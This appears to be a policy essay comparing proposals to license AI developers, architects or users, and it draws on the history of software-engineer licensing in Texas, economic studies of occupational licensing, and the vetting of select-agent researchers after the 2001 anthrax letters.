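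Strümke and colleagues also prefer rules for developers to rules for companies because they expect companies to search for loopholes. But licensing developers leaves an obvious loophole too, since a company that can dispute whether its products are high-risk can also dispute whether its employees are AI developers. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and quote other scholars who called the lack of agreed definitions of AI, profession and professional ethics "a perfect definitional storm", but they leave the definition of an AI professional to others.

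The evidence that developers face this dilemma is mostly anecdotal. Strümke and her co-authors generalised the hiring example from conversations at conferences, where developers asked them whether to risk their jobs over work they thought unethical. They also cite Google's firing of AI ethics researchers, but warn against generalising from single cases. These accounts show that some developers feel trapped, but not how many do or how many would refuse such work if a licence protected them.

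### Every engineer, or one signature

Sharma would require engineers who build commercial AI products to hold a licence. To get one, they would complete standardised training and demonstrate competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical guidelines for their area of work, and anyone who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. Engineers would write the standards and police themselves, because Sharma thinks governments lack the expertise and are too easily influenced by the industry. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes such a system as "self-governance with the force of law" and adds fines and suspensions as lesser penalties.

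Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months. One review she cites covered 731 systems meant to diagnose patients or predict how their illness would develop. It found five prognostic tools that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another examined 62 systems that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. The faults included basic errors in training and testing, yet hospitals were already using some of the tools. Developers had taken four weeks to build, test and deploy at least one of them.

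A competence test might have kept some of those errors out. But the reviews examined products, and nobody knows how many of the builders would have failed the test. Some may have known the correct method and skipped it because hospitals were desperate. A regulator who checked each tool before hospitals could buy it would have caught errors caused by carelessness as well as ignorance. Sharma would answer that a licensed engineer who made basic errors in a life-or-death system would be committing malpractice, and would therefore hesitate to sell it.

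Sharma also expects personal liability to help engineers stand up to their employers. In the Fordham University interview *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, she compared engineers with the accountants at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The public relied on those accountants and needed them to care about more than their client. An engineer who could be held liable for malpractice can cite that risk when refusing an order, and her manager has to take it seriously. The risk carries less weight if the company promises to pay any damages, but the company cannot restore a licence she has lost.

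*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing far fewer people. It calls for a new statutory profession, meaning one whose members answer to a regulator and the courts under an act of parliament. Its members, provisionally called AI Architects, would have to sign off certain AI systems during development and again at deployment. Other programmers could work without a licence. An architect would check the data and the methods, oversee any substantial later change, and give the people affected by a system an honest explanation of how it reaches its decisions. NiFhaolain and colleagues warn that a company can currently shape such an explanation to suit itself. For instance, a bank employee could disguise an improper reason for refusing a loan.

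The regulator would set the educational requirements and start disciplinary proceedings against architects who breached the rules. In the most serious cases, a court would strike them off the register. Anyone they had harmed could separately sue them for negligence. Architects would carry professional indemnity insurance so that compensation did not depend on their savings. NiFhaolain and colleagues checked the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland in a European Commission database and found that 69 required such insurance. All 69 involved risks to health, safety or rights. The researchers argue that AI can harm people in all three ways, yet nobody regulates the individuals who build it.

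In return, the law would protect an architect who refused to sign. Her professional duties would take precedence over her duties as an employee, as they do for in-house solicitors, and firing her for carrying them out could count as wrongful dismissal. This addresses the social dilemma more directly than a shared code does, because it protects the person who objects even when a less scrupulous colleague would sign instead.

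NiFhaolain and colleagues would introduce the profession gradually. Governments would first require an architect's approval for the AI systems they buy, and could compare human rights breaches in systems with and without that approval. This would test whether licensing helps, and the other schemes lack such a test.

| Proposal | Who needs a licence | Who grants it | What the applicant must show | How a person loses it |
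|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt | At first, developers of high-risk or public-sector AI | Left open | Left open | Left open, with medicine as the model |
| Strümke and colleagues | All developers of medium- and high-risk AI | A national certification scheme; developers' organisations keep the register | Commitment to a common code | Unethical conduct |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The architect who signs off a system | A regulator created by statute | Prescribed education and qualifications | Disciplinary proceedings, in serious cases before a court |
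| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | The profession's own institutions | Standardised training and competence | Failure to meet a minimum standard of care |

The architect scheme largely avoids the question of who counts as an AI developer, since the law has to define only the signature, but it places a heavy burden on the person who signs. Mittelstadt points out that large teams build these systems, that often no single member understands the whole, and that engineers can rarely trace a fault to one decision. A structural engineer who signs the drawings for a bridge can calculate the load it will bear, whereas an AI Architect would be personally liable for behaviour that nobody can fully predict. Insurers might well refuse to cover the most capable systems, and if no architect would sign without cover, nobody could lawfully deploy them. Some people would welcome that outcome,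 but parliament ought to choose it openly.

None of the four proposals is designed for frontier AI. The categories that Strümke and colleagues adopt depend mainly on what a system is for, such as hiring or policing, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose during training. An engineer who adapts the model for hiring would therefore need a licence, while the people who developed it might not. Sharma's rule would cover a frontier model that a company sells, but it is less clear whether it would cover one kept for the company's own research, which could also be stolen or escape control.

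### A licence for users

The proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would license the people who use advanced models and leave the regulation of developers to other laws. Anyone who wanted to use a system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act would first have to pass a course on safety and ethics. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the syllabus, independent organisations would run the courses and issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies that offered advanced systems would have to check that each customer had a licence, and both sides would face penalties for breaking the rules.

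The licence's proponents estimate that the course and examination would take five to twelve hours. They considered background checks like those some countries require of gun buyers, and cite a 15% fall in homicides associated with such checks in the United States. They decided against checks for AI users because they would make the licence slower to obtain, more expensive and less popular.

That decision leaves the scheme with a test that doesn't match its main purpose, which is to prevent misuse. A short examination tests competence, and a fraudster can pass it as easily as anyone else and might learn something useful from the course. The licence would do more against careless users, and it would create a record of who had access to a model. The proponents also expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, which gives the issuing organisations a reason to make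 their examinations easy.

One commenter argued that any licence requirement should be rejected simply because it relies on the threat of sending armed officers after people who disobey. This argument applies equally to licences for drivers and surgeons, so it will persuade only people who oppose those too. He also predicted that the licence would test obedience to whatever rules a committee and pressure groups had devised, and that companies would use it to hold back competitors. He compared it with earlier government restrictions on cryptography, which applied only to exports. He also did not want China and Russia to have a vote on what software he could use.

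The worry about competitors is stronger for developer licences, since established engineers would help decide how many new ones to admit. Sharma discusses this risk of professional protectionism in her article. Economists have studied it in many licensed occupations, and it was one of the issues when American states considered licensing software engineers. The international vote is a difficulty mainly for the user licence, because medicine and law have national or local regulators. But users could avoid a national licence by turning to a foreign service, as the proponents of the driver's licence concede.

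### The character test for lawyers

If AI development became a licensed profession modelled on law, it would probably have a character test too. Before an American state admits a lawyer to the bar, its examiners ask about her past conduct and decide whether she has the good moral character to practise. In *Virtue and the Law* (2018), the legal scholar Deborah Rhode wrote that licensing laws cover almost a third of the American workforce and typically require proof of good character.

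Rhode's earlier article, *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 1985, became a standard critique of the bar's character test. Levin (2023) revisited it and found that not much had changed. Decisions were still subjective, and the public could learn little about how examiners reached them. The information examiners asked for had little connection with later misconduct by lawyers. The process also discouraged some people from considering a legal career, much as the Singularity Institute's recruitment page had frightened off able volunteers.

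Bar examiners refuse very few applicants on character grounds, and critics have found no evidence that the refusals protect the public. A defender can reply that dishonest people may not apply because they expect to fail. Data on admitted lawyers alone cannot settle this, because it leaves out the people who never applied. But a low refusal rate limits how much misconduct the examiners can prevent directly. If 100 of 10,000 applicants would one day commit serious misconduct and the examiners refuse 20 people, they can stop at most 20 of the 100, even if every refusal is correct.

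Refusing more people would bring a different problem, because most of those refused could be people who would never have offended. Suppose a questionnaire flags half of the future offenders and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 50 of the 100 offenders and 495 of the 9,900 other applicants, so about 91% of the people flagged would be false positives. These figures are invented, and a better questionnaire would make fewer errors. But any test for rare misconduct faces the same difficulty, and serious sabotage by AI researchers is presumably much rarer than misconduct by lawyers.

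Examiners question some kinds of applicant more closely than others. Levin criticises questions about mental health, and about conduct that was once a crime but no longer is. A student who knows that examiners will ask about psychiatric treatment has a reason to avoid it, and avoiding it is unlikely to make her a safer lawyer. In the 1950s, New Mexico's examiners refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination, citing his past membership of the Communist Party, his use of false names and his arrests. The United States Supreme Court overturned the refusal in *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), and held that a state's requirements for lawyers must have a rational connection with their fitness to practise.

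An AI licensing board would find it hard to show that facts about an applicant's past predict later misconduct. Bar examiners could compare their questions with decades of disciplinary cases, if they chose to. A new board would have no such cases, so its members would have to guess which facts about a 25-year-old's past predict that she will hide a failed safety test at 35.

In a 2018 article, Rhode questioned whether anyone can make such a prediction. The law assumes that people have a settled disposition that determines how they behave in any situation, but Rhode reviewed psychological research that challenges this assumption. If circumstances matter as much as that research suggests, an honest applicant may hide the failed test because her manager has promised a launch date, and an applicant with a poor record may behave well in a laboratory that rewards candour.

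### The engineer and the company

The same doubt applies to licensing as a whole, and Mittelstadt raised it directly after proposing licences. Many AI ethics initiatives, he wrote, produce something like a professional code, which addresses individual behaviour and largely leaves the legitimacy of the company's product and business interests unquestioned. In his view, this conveniently turns the debate towards unethical individuals and away from "the collective failure of unethical organisations and business models". Developers will always work within limits their employers set. He therefore wanted ethical rules for AI companies as well as for their employees.

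Advocates of licensing present it as an addition to corporate accountability. NiFhaolain and colleagues write that personal responsibility would not absolve corporations. They argue that company law exists partly to shield individuals from liability, so a rule aimed only at the company may leave nobody personally answerable for harm. Strümke and colleagues say that they address only the developers' part of the problem and that large technology companies must also be regulated. Sharma considers regulation and lawsuits vital but insufficient, because she believes that most harm from AI begins with engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to.

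The reply is convincing for engineers who don't know how, because training and an examination can help them. For those following orders, the outcome depends on whether the licence gives them power as well as exposing them to blame. If an engineer could lose her licence but had no protection when she refused an order, she would be a convenient scapegoat. After a disaster, the company could point to her signature and the licensing board could strike her off, while the executives who set the deadline kept their posts.

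The architect scheme offers the most protection, because it restricts dismissal. But a company can still give the next project of an architect who refuses to sign to someone more willing, or hire a replacement who knows that the last architect left after refusing. If four of the five architects who examine a system refuse, the company still has the one signature it needs. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report every refusal, with the architect's reasons, to the regulator before asking anyone else to sign.

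## The attempt to license software engineers in the United States

The United States has already tried licensing individual software engineers, but hardly anyone applied for a licence. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers added software engineering to the specialities it licensed, making Texas the first state to license software engineers. The state had reserved the title "engineer" for licence holders since 1937.

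Donald Bagert, who sat on the board's advisory committee on software, described the first four years of licensing in Communications of the ACM in November 2002. A bill to halt it died in committee in 1999. Opponents of licensing had warned that companies would leave Texas, but Bagert knew of no evidence that any had. By May 2002 the board's website listed 44 licence holders who specialised in software, at employers such as IBM, Motorola and the US Air Force.

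Texas could license software engineers before a software examination existed because it waived the examinations for people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree. These applicants needed more endorsements from licensed engineers and faced closer scrutiny. The state's licensing board closed this route in 2006, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). From then until 2013, applicants had to take an examination in another branch of engineering.

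Two computer scientists at Rice University in Texas, Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, had feared that licensing would force universities to teach a standard curriculum. In their Communications of the ACM article *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, also from November 2002, they reported that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about a licence in four years. The only change at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

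### Four steps and an exemption

Software engineers did not get a licence of their own. They had to become professional engineers, under rules that states had written for people who design bridges and boilers. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the later software examination, listed the usual steps in Communications of the ACM in 2014:

1. A bachelor's degree in software engineering from an accredited programme, of which the country then had 21.
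2. The Fundamentals of Engineering examination, with 180 multiple-choice questions. All engineers answered the same 120 questions in the morning, on subjects that included chemistry, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Software engineers shared the other 60 with electrical and computer engineers.
3. Usually at least four years of relevant work under a licensed engineer.
4. A second examination, on the principles and practice of software engineering.

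Applicants also had to show good moral character. Some states accepted extra experience instead of the required degree. The third step must have been difficult for applicants at software companies that employed no licensed engineers.

Most programmers never had to take any of these steps. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired a task force on licensing for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), wrote in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM, 2002) that nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company or for the federal government. An independent consultant needed a licence to do the same work. Since companies write almost all safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can injure or kill, the law would have exempted nearly everyone who wrote it.

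By 2014 Laplante counted 40 states that required certain software engineers to hold a licence. He described the exemptions as narrower, mainly for utilities and manufacturers, and reported that the examiners wanted states to reduce them. Even so, he believed only a very small percentage of software professionals would need a licence.

### Why the ACM withdrew

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body, at first agreed to help write the licensing examinations, according to an early article in Communications of the ACM. But in May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing "premature" and doubted that it would make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM left the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. The ACM also said, in its official statement in Communications of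 the ACM, that a field can be a profession without licensing.

The task force under Knight and Leveson studied licensing for people who write safety-critical software and unanimously rejected it. One reason was that software engineers had no comprehensive, agreed body of knowledge on which to base an examination. An IEEE committee was trying to write one down, but it had excluded the special knowledge needed for safety-critical systems, even though those systems were the main reason for wanting a licence. Researchers had also tested few software engineering techniques scientifically, so experts would have struggled to agree on what to include.

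The existing examinations suited the work badly. Studying thermodynamics and fluid mechanics for them would leave students less time for computer science. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges to subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test whether somebody can build a safe system. Updating an exam took about three years, while the technology changed continually. The examiners set the pass mark at minimal competence. A higher standard would have excluded many people from a field that was short of them, and the task force thought nobody would accept that.

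The council also worried that a licence would give false assurance. The public would take it as authoritative proof that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and the council thought the field too immature to promise this. A state licence did not even certify knowledge of software, since most states licensed people simply as a "Professional Engineer" and holders judged for themselves which work they were competent to do. The same worry applies to a licence for frontier AI researchers, because nobody yet knows how to show that the most capable systems are safe.

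Knight and Leveson also expected licensing to expose software engineers to malpractice claims. American courts had consistently refused to hear such claims because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Over time, juries and insurers might decide what counted as good engineering, and an engineer might then have to choose between the practice her insurer recommended and the one she thought safer. Sharma counts this liability among the benefits of a licence for AI engineers, but the ACM's task force feared it because software engineers had no clear professional standard for a jury to apply.

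### An examination with few candidates

Supporters of licensing continued without the ACM. The National Society of Professional Engineers, two bodies of the IEEE and the Texas board formed a consortium to develop a national software examination. According to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, ten state licensing boards wrote in support. Bagert had predicted in 2002 that the process might take ten years or more. The examination was first held in April 2013, when twelve people took it and six passed.

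The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two consecutive sittings. When it reviewed the software examination in January 2018, 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Another 19 registered for April 2018. The council's directors accepted a recommendation to discontinue the examination, and the last sitting was in April 2019. The final total was probably a little over 100, because the figure of 81 given in later accounts apparently leaves out the last two sittings.

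NCEES statistics for one sitting show 16 first-time candidates in software engineering, 63% of whom passed, compared with 1,608 in electrical power. Nuclear engineering was also a small subject, with 25 first-time candidates.

IEEE-USA InSight partly blames the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, because many competent software engineers had not studied what it covered. Laplante thought the unfamiliar subjects were a small part of the test and that candidates could learn them in a review course. The exemptions probably mattered more, because they let most programmers work without a licence. Most electrical engineers could do so too, and although they had their own examination and a degree that prepared them for it, only about 10% held a licence in 2001, compared with about 40% of civil engineers.

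Although the software examination has ended, software engineers can still apply for a licence through the computer engineering examination, which includes software design.

### The case for a signature

Civil engineers hold licences more often than software engineers because the law requires their signatures. A state agency that approves plans for a road or a building may require a licensed engineer to authorise them. Only that engineer needs the licence, however many people worked on the design. The signature also shows the state which engineer to question if the structure fails.

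Laplante had written against licensing software engineers as recently as 2005. He changed his mind partly because he read a history of medical licensing in the United States and learned that it, too, had been fiercely disputed. In his talk *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, Laplante (2011) gave the example of a hot pizza vending machine that explodes because of a software error and badly burns two people. A young entrepreneur with no formal education had written the code in a basement and sold it to a company. Laplante asked who was liable and whether anyone could have reduced the risk.

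A compulsory signature would answer both questions fairly well. Before the company could sell the machine, a licensed engineer would have to examine the code and accept responsibility for it. But a state that exempts manufacturers might not require the signature, because the company makes a product. To require it, the legislature would have to remove the exemption for that kind of machine.

A licensing scheme would also have to specify which systems need a signature and what the engineer signs. Laplante admitted that states had not settled this, or who is responsible for a failure when several systems interact. He noted that other branches of engineering had faced similar questions and resolved them with experience. Software may take longer because a company can change a program every week after the engineer has signed it, unlike the drawings for a finished bridge. The proposal for AI Architects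 deals with this by requiring them to oversee every substantial change, which is practical for a hospital's diagnostic tool but would be much harder for a general-purpose model that other companies adapt to thousands of uses.

### The 2022 review

In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), Emily Hadley of the research institute RTI International reviewed this history to judge whether licences for AI developers would work, and called the picture "bleak". She compared nine policies, and the table shows her ratings for four of them.

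| Policy | Barriers to wide adoption | Likelihood of voluntary use | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or certification for AI developers | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits or assessments before deployment | High | Medium | High |
| Accountability after deployment | High | Low | High |
| Statements of AI ethics | Low | High | Low |

Hadley rated voluntary use low because developers had shown little interest in the past. She rated the barriers high partly because there is no clear definition of an AI developer, a problem that also troubled the ACM's task force. She expected only a medium impact because individuals acting alone cannot ensure responsible AI. These ratings are one researcher's judgements from the literature, not measurements, but they follow reasonably from the Texas record.

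She proposed a mandate limited to particular roles, products or industries. She advised professional societies to make this a high priority and to work with federal agencies. Those agencies might require a certificate before anyone deployed a specific technology. She suggested no investment by Congress or the states, partly because differing state rules would be frustrating for a technology that crosses borders. But American states grant most occupational licences, so her plan would more easily produce a certificate tied to certain products than a general licence to develop AI.

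### What licences cost in other occupations

A mandatory licence without exemptions would avoid the problem of low demand. Economists have studied the effects of such licences in other occupations, mostly by comparing American states that require one with states that don't.

Blair and Chung (2018) compared whole states in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* and estimated that licensing reduced an occupation's share of workers by 17% to 19%. They used a 2015 national survey of workers and treated an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there reported having a licence.

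But states may differ in other ways, so Blair and Chung also compared counties on either side of a state border, where workers face similar local conditions but different licensing laws. The estimated reduction rose to 27%. It was between 28% and 33% when they changed the year, the source of licensing data, or the comparison occupation. The border sample covered parts of only 17 states and the District of Columbia, so it may not represent the whole country.

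The results for particular groups were much less stable. In the comparison of whole states, licensing reduced employment among black men by about 19%. In the border comparison, the estimate was a 9% increase that was not statistically significant. Black workers appear in too few of the border observations to support a firm conclusion.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, asked whether the benefits of licences justify this loss. They used data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations from 2015 to 2018. They measured the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state, and adjusted for differences between occupations and between states. They assumed that the remaining variation was arbitrary. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and neighbouring Wisconsin does not.

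Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. To turn these figures into gains and losses, Kleiner and Soltas reasoned from people's choices. If workers leave an occupation after licensing, higher wages cannot have made up for the cost of the training. If customers' total spending on it falls, the service has become worse value. For a small increase in the required training, the proportional change in the occupation's surplus, meaning its total value to workers and customers, is

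(1/σ) × Δlog(employment share) + [(1 + η)/(η(ε − 1))] × Δlog(wage bill).

Here σ measures how readily workers change occupation when pay changes, ε measures how readily customers switch to other services, and 1/η measures how far people adjust their hours when wages change. Multiplying the three effects above shows that the wage bill, the total pay of everyone in the occupation, falls by about 16%, so both terms are negative.

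Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing reduces the surplus by about 12%, with workers bearing about 70% of that loss and customers 30%. Customers are willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offsets about 80% of the higher prices.

Direct evidence on quality is less favourable. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a website where people hire tradesmen for home improvements, and found that customers responded more to reviews than to verified licences. The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. The working-paper version of the study associated stricter licensing with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is an incomplete measure of quality, because customers can see that a door hangs badly but may give a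 good review to an electrician whose wiring later causes a fire.

### Risks to third parties

Such a fire may also burn the neighbour's house, and these estimates leave out the neighbour's loss. Kleiner and Soltas say they assume away harm to third parties, such as people who walk past a construction site. The customer who pays for the building has less reason to pay for the safety of passers-by. Advocates of vetting AI researchers mostly want to protect people who are not the laboratory's customers, so the 12% loss does not account for the main benefit these advocates claim.

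That benefit could easily reverse the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier AI research creates a surplus of $10 billion a year and a licence destroys 12% of it, or $1.2 billion. Suppose too that an accident costing outsiders $5 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. The licence would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an accident by at least 24%, but society would lose if the reduction were only 5%. None of these studies measured how much a licence reduces rare accidents, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

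The 12% also can't simply be applied to another occupation. Kleiner and Soltas based their main findings on occupations that some states license and others don't, and they describe those findings as uninformative about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they estimated that licences raise customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. For occupations that no state licenses, they estimated an average effect of zero. AI research is unlicensed everywhere, but perhaps only because it is new.

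These licences also mostly require training, and Kleiner and Soltas model them as time a worker must spend before starting. A check on character or loyalty might take little time and still exclude an applicant permanently, so the estimates are a poor guide to the economic cost of such a check or to whom it would exclude.

The studies are more useful as a warning that licensing can reduce the number of people who enter an occupation. A requirement to train before starting work can discourage people who would have passed, and the losses in ordinary occupations are large. Blair and Chung also cite research by Johnson and Kleiner, which found that state-specific licences reduced movement between states by 36%, while national licences had no negative effect. This supports the ACM task force's complaint that a programmer might need a licence in every state where her company had an office.

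Engineering is the closest occupation that economists have examined. In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) found that licensing had small and often statistically insignificant effects on engineers' wages and hours. They concluded that the regulation was too diffuse to influence either, as one would expect where most engineers can work without a licence. If every frontier AI researcher needed a licence, employers could no longer avoid the cost by hiring unlicensed people, so the findings on engineers would be a poor guide to how many researchers the field would lose.

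## Vetting scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

Biologists agreed on limits to dangerous research long before anyone asked them to prove that they were fit to do it. Their voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, ended with a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The roughly 140 participants, most of them molecular biologists, agreed that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory should be. For many experiments, they also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued similar guidelines for the institutions it funded.

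The Asilomar limits applied to experiments, not to people. The participants expected the head of a laboratory to train her staff, but anyone with a job in a suitable laboratory could do the work. This made sense because they were mainly worried about accidents. A well-sealed room contains mistakes whether or not the scientist is careful, though it doesn't stop a scientist from carrying a sample out. The United States began to vet pathogen researchers as a group only after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI eventually blamed on a scientist at an Army laboratory.

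### A search of the records

The anthrax letters posted to journalists and members of Congress in September and October 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 listed categories of people who may not handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 set up a system for identifying those people. A laboratory may not give anyone access to these substances until the government has approved that person, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The substances, legally known as select agents, include the Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

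Under the guidance in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, anyone who can gain possession of a select agent has "access" to it, even in a laboratory that only stores it. A technician who can open the freezer where the agent is kept therefore needs the same approval as the scientist who runs the experiments.

The FBI carries out the check, called a security risk assessment, by searching electronic records. Federal law bars:

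- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the country illegally
- people whom an authority has formally found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, and anyone acting for those governments
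- members and agents of terrorist organisations.

The government may also refuse someone whom it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Nothing on the list concerns competence, and nobody interviews the applicant. The government judges character and loyalty from recorded facts such as a conviction or a passport. This method is crude, but applicants can find out in advance whether they are disqualified, unlike law students facing the bar's character test.

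At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered institutions had approval to work with select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals and approvals of people who work at more than one institution. It refused 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used drugs illegally, one was under indictment and one had been officially found mentally incompetent. Nobody was refused for links with terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost. In 2023 the programme had 8,599 active assessments and refused 17 people. It has refused between 10 and 30 people each year since 2015.

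As with the bar's character test, the low number of refusals doesn't show whether the check deters unsuitable people, whether laboratories turn them away first, or whether there were hardly any to begin with.

According to the same annual report, nobody reported a theft of a select agent in 2024. Laboratories reported nine losses, eight of which resulted from poor record-keeping. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, which include spills, needle injuries and animal bites. As a result, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, but none of the releases made anyone ill. Most happened at unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples without knowing what is in them. Preventing such accidents takes competence and good equipment, which the FBI does not assess.

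In 2012, regulators added a second check for Tier 1 agents, the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm in an attack. The institution itself must assess whether an employee is suitable before she gets access, and must keep assessing her afterwards. It also needs procedures for staff to report anything about themselves or a colleague that could make that person's access unsafe. Under the regulations, the institution decides what to examine. It might verify an employee's qualifications, call her former employers and interview her.

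Of the two checks, only the FBI's is collective vetting. A scientist whom one institution finds unsuitable can apply to another, and 119 institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents in 2024.

### Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had worked there since 1980, and his research included the anthrax vaccine. He kept a flask of anthrax spores in a sealed suite of laboratories. ProPublica reported that he died of an overdose in July 2008, soon after learning that prosecutors wanted to charge him with five murders. Because of his death, the case never went to trial.

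In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel to examine Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing other attacks. The panel found that he had told a psychiatrist about a dangerous side of himself roughly a year before the Army hired him. CBS News reported that he named her on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, without which he would have had no access to anthrax before or after 2001. The information was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued", according to a passage of the report that Good Morning America quoted. Lawfare reported that the panel also believed only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment, shortly before his death, had prevented a mass shooting.

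On this account, the Army had an adequate rule but failed to apply it. An investigator only had to contact the psychiatrist named on the form. The records check that Congress introduced after the letters would have helped less. It covers formal findings and commitments to an institution, and visits to a psychiatrist produce neither, so Ivins would probably have passed it until the last weeks of his life.

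The panel was not well placed to be impartial. Most of its nine members were psychiatrists, and its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted with the FBI on the anthrax investigation. A commentary in The Hospitalist objected that ethical guidelines caution experts against combining these roles, which can bias their opinions. It added that Ivins's distasteful traits might persuade readers of his guilt. The panel also had hindsight and access to sealed medical records, which the Justice Department had obtained by court order after Ivins's death. To its credit, it did not claim to have found a way to recognise potential bioterrorists. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) records that no member believed a bioterrorist profile exists. Most people with a troubled psychiatric history never attack anyone, and a rule broad enough to exclude Ivins would also exclude many of them.

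There are doubts about the science too. Prosecutors called the genetic link between the spores in the letters and those in Ivins's flask their most direct evidence in an otherwise largely circumstantial case. But the National Academies, which reviewed the science for the FBI in 2011, found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder. If the spores did come from it, someone must have grown more in at least one further step and then purified them, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Emptywheel (2011). The spores sent to New York also had different physical properties from those sent to Washington. The reviewers concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

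The Justice Department said that as many as 419 people besides Ivins had access to the flask or to spores he had shared with colleagues and outside researchers, and that the FBI had ruled them out.

One interview in 1980 might have saved five lives if Ivins was guilty, but if he was innocent, it would have ended a vaccine researcher's career and the real attacker would still have posted the letters. Either way, the large number of people with access made the spores harder to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 8,902 people approved in 2024 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever misusing a select agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is then about 59%. Vetting that removed half of the dangerous people would reduce it to about 36%. Giving access to half as many people, chosen at random, would have the same effect without the need to predict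 who is dangerous, but it would also shut out thousands of harmless researchers.

### The advisory board's advice

After the FBI identified Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to make people with access to select agents more reliable. One option was to copy the US personnel reliability programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons. These may include background investigations, security clearances, medical and psychological examinations, lie detector tests, drug tests and credit checks. Supervisors also keep monitoring people after they start work.

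NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (May 2009) advised against a national programme of this kind. The board found very little evidence that the additional tests could predict who would become a threat. It thought the danger from insiders was uncertain but, judging by history, probably small. It also thought burdensome checks might discourage the most talented young scientists, who could choose other fields, and push the research out of universities or out of the country. It suggested that such checks could even increase the danger by isolating the researchers who stayed.

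It also thought methods developed for weapons were poorly suited to pathogens. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist could find them in soil or an infected animal. A few cells can multiply into a large quantity, which makes an inventory far less informative than a count of warheads. Nuclear weapons research was secret from the beginning, and people who entered it expected strict security. But almost all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities that share materials with laboratories abroad.

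Instead, the board wanted the FBI to close gaps in the existing check. It wanted institutions to strengthen what it called a culture of responsibility, in which leaders pay attention to their staff and colleagues raise concerns. It also recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk. Regulators later divided it by creating Tier 1. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, a follow-up report by the board discussed local measures that might help: video monitoring and a "two-person rule", under which nobody works with a pathogen alone.

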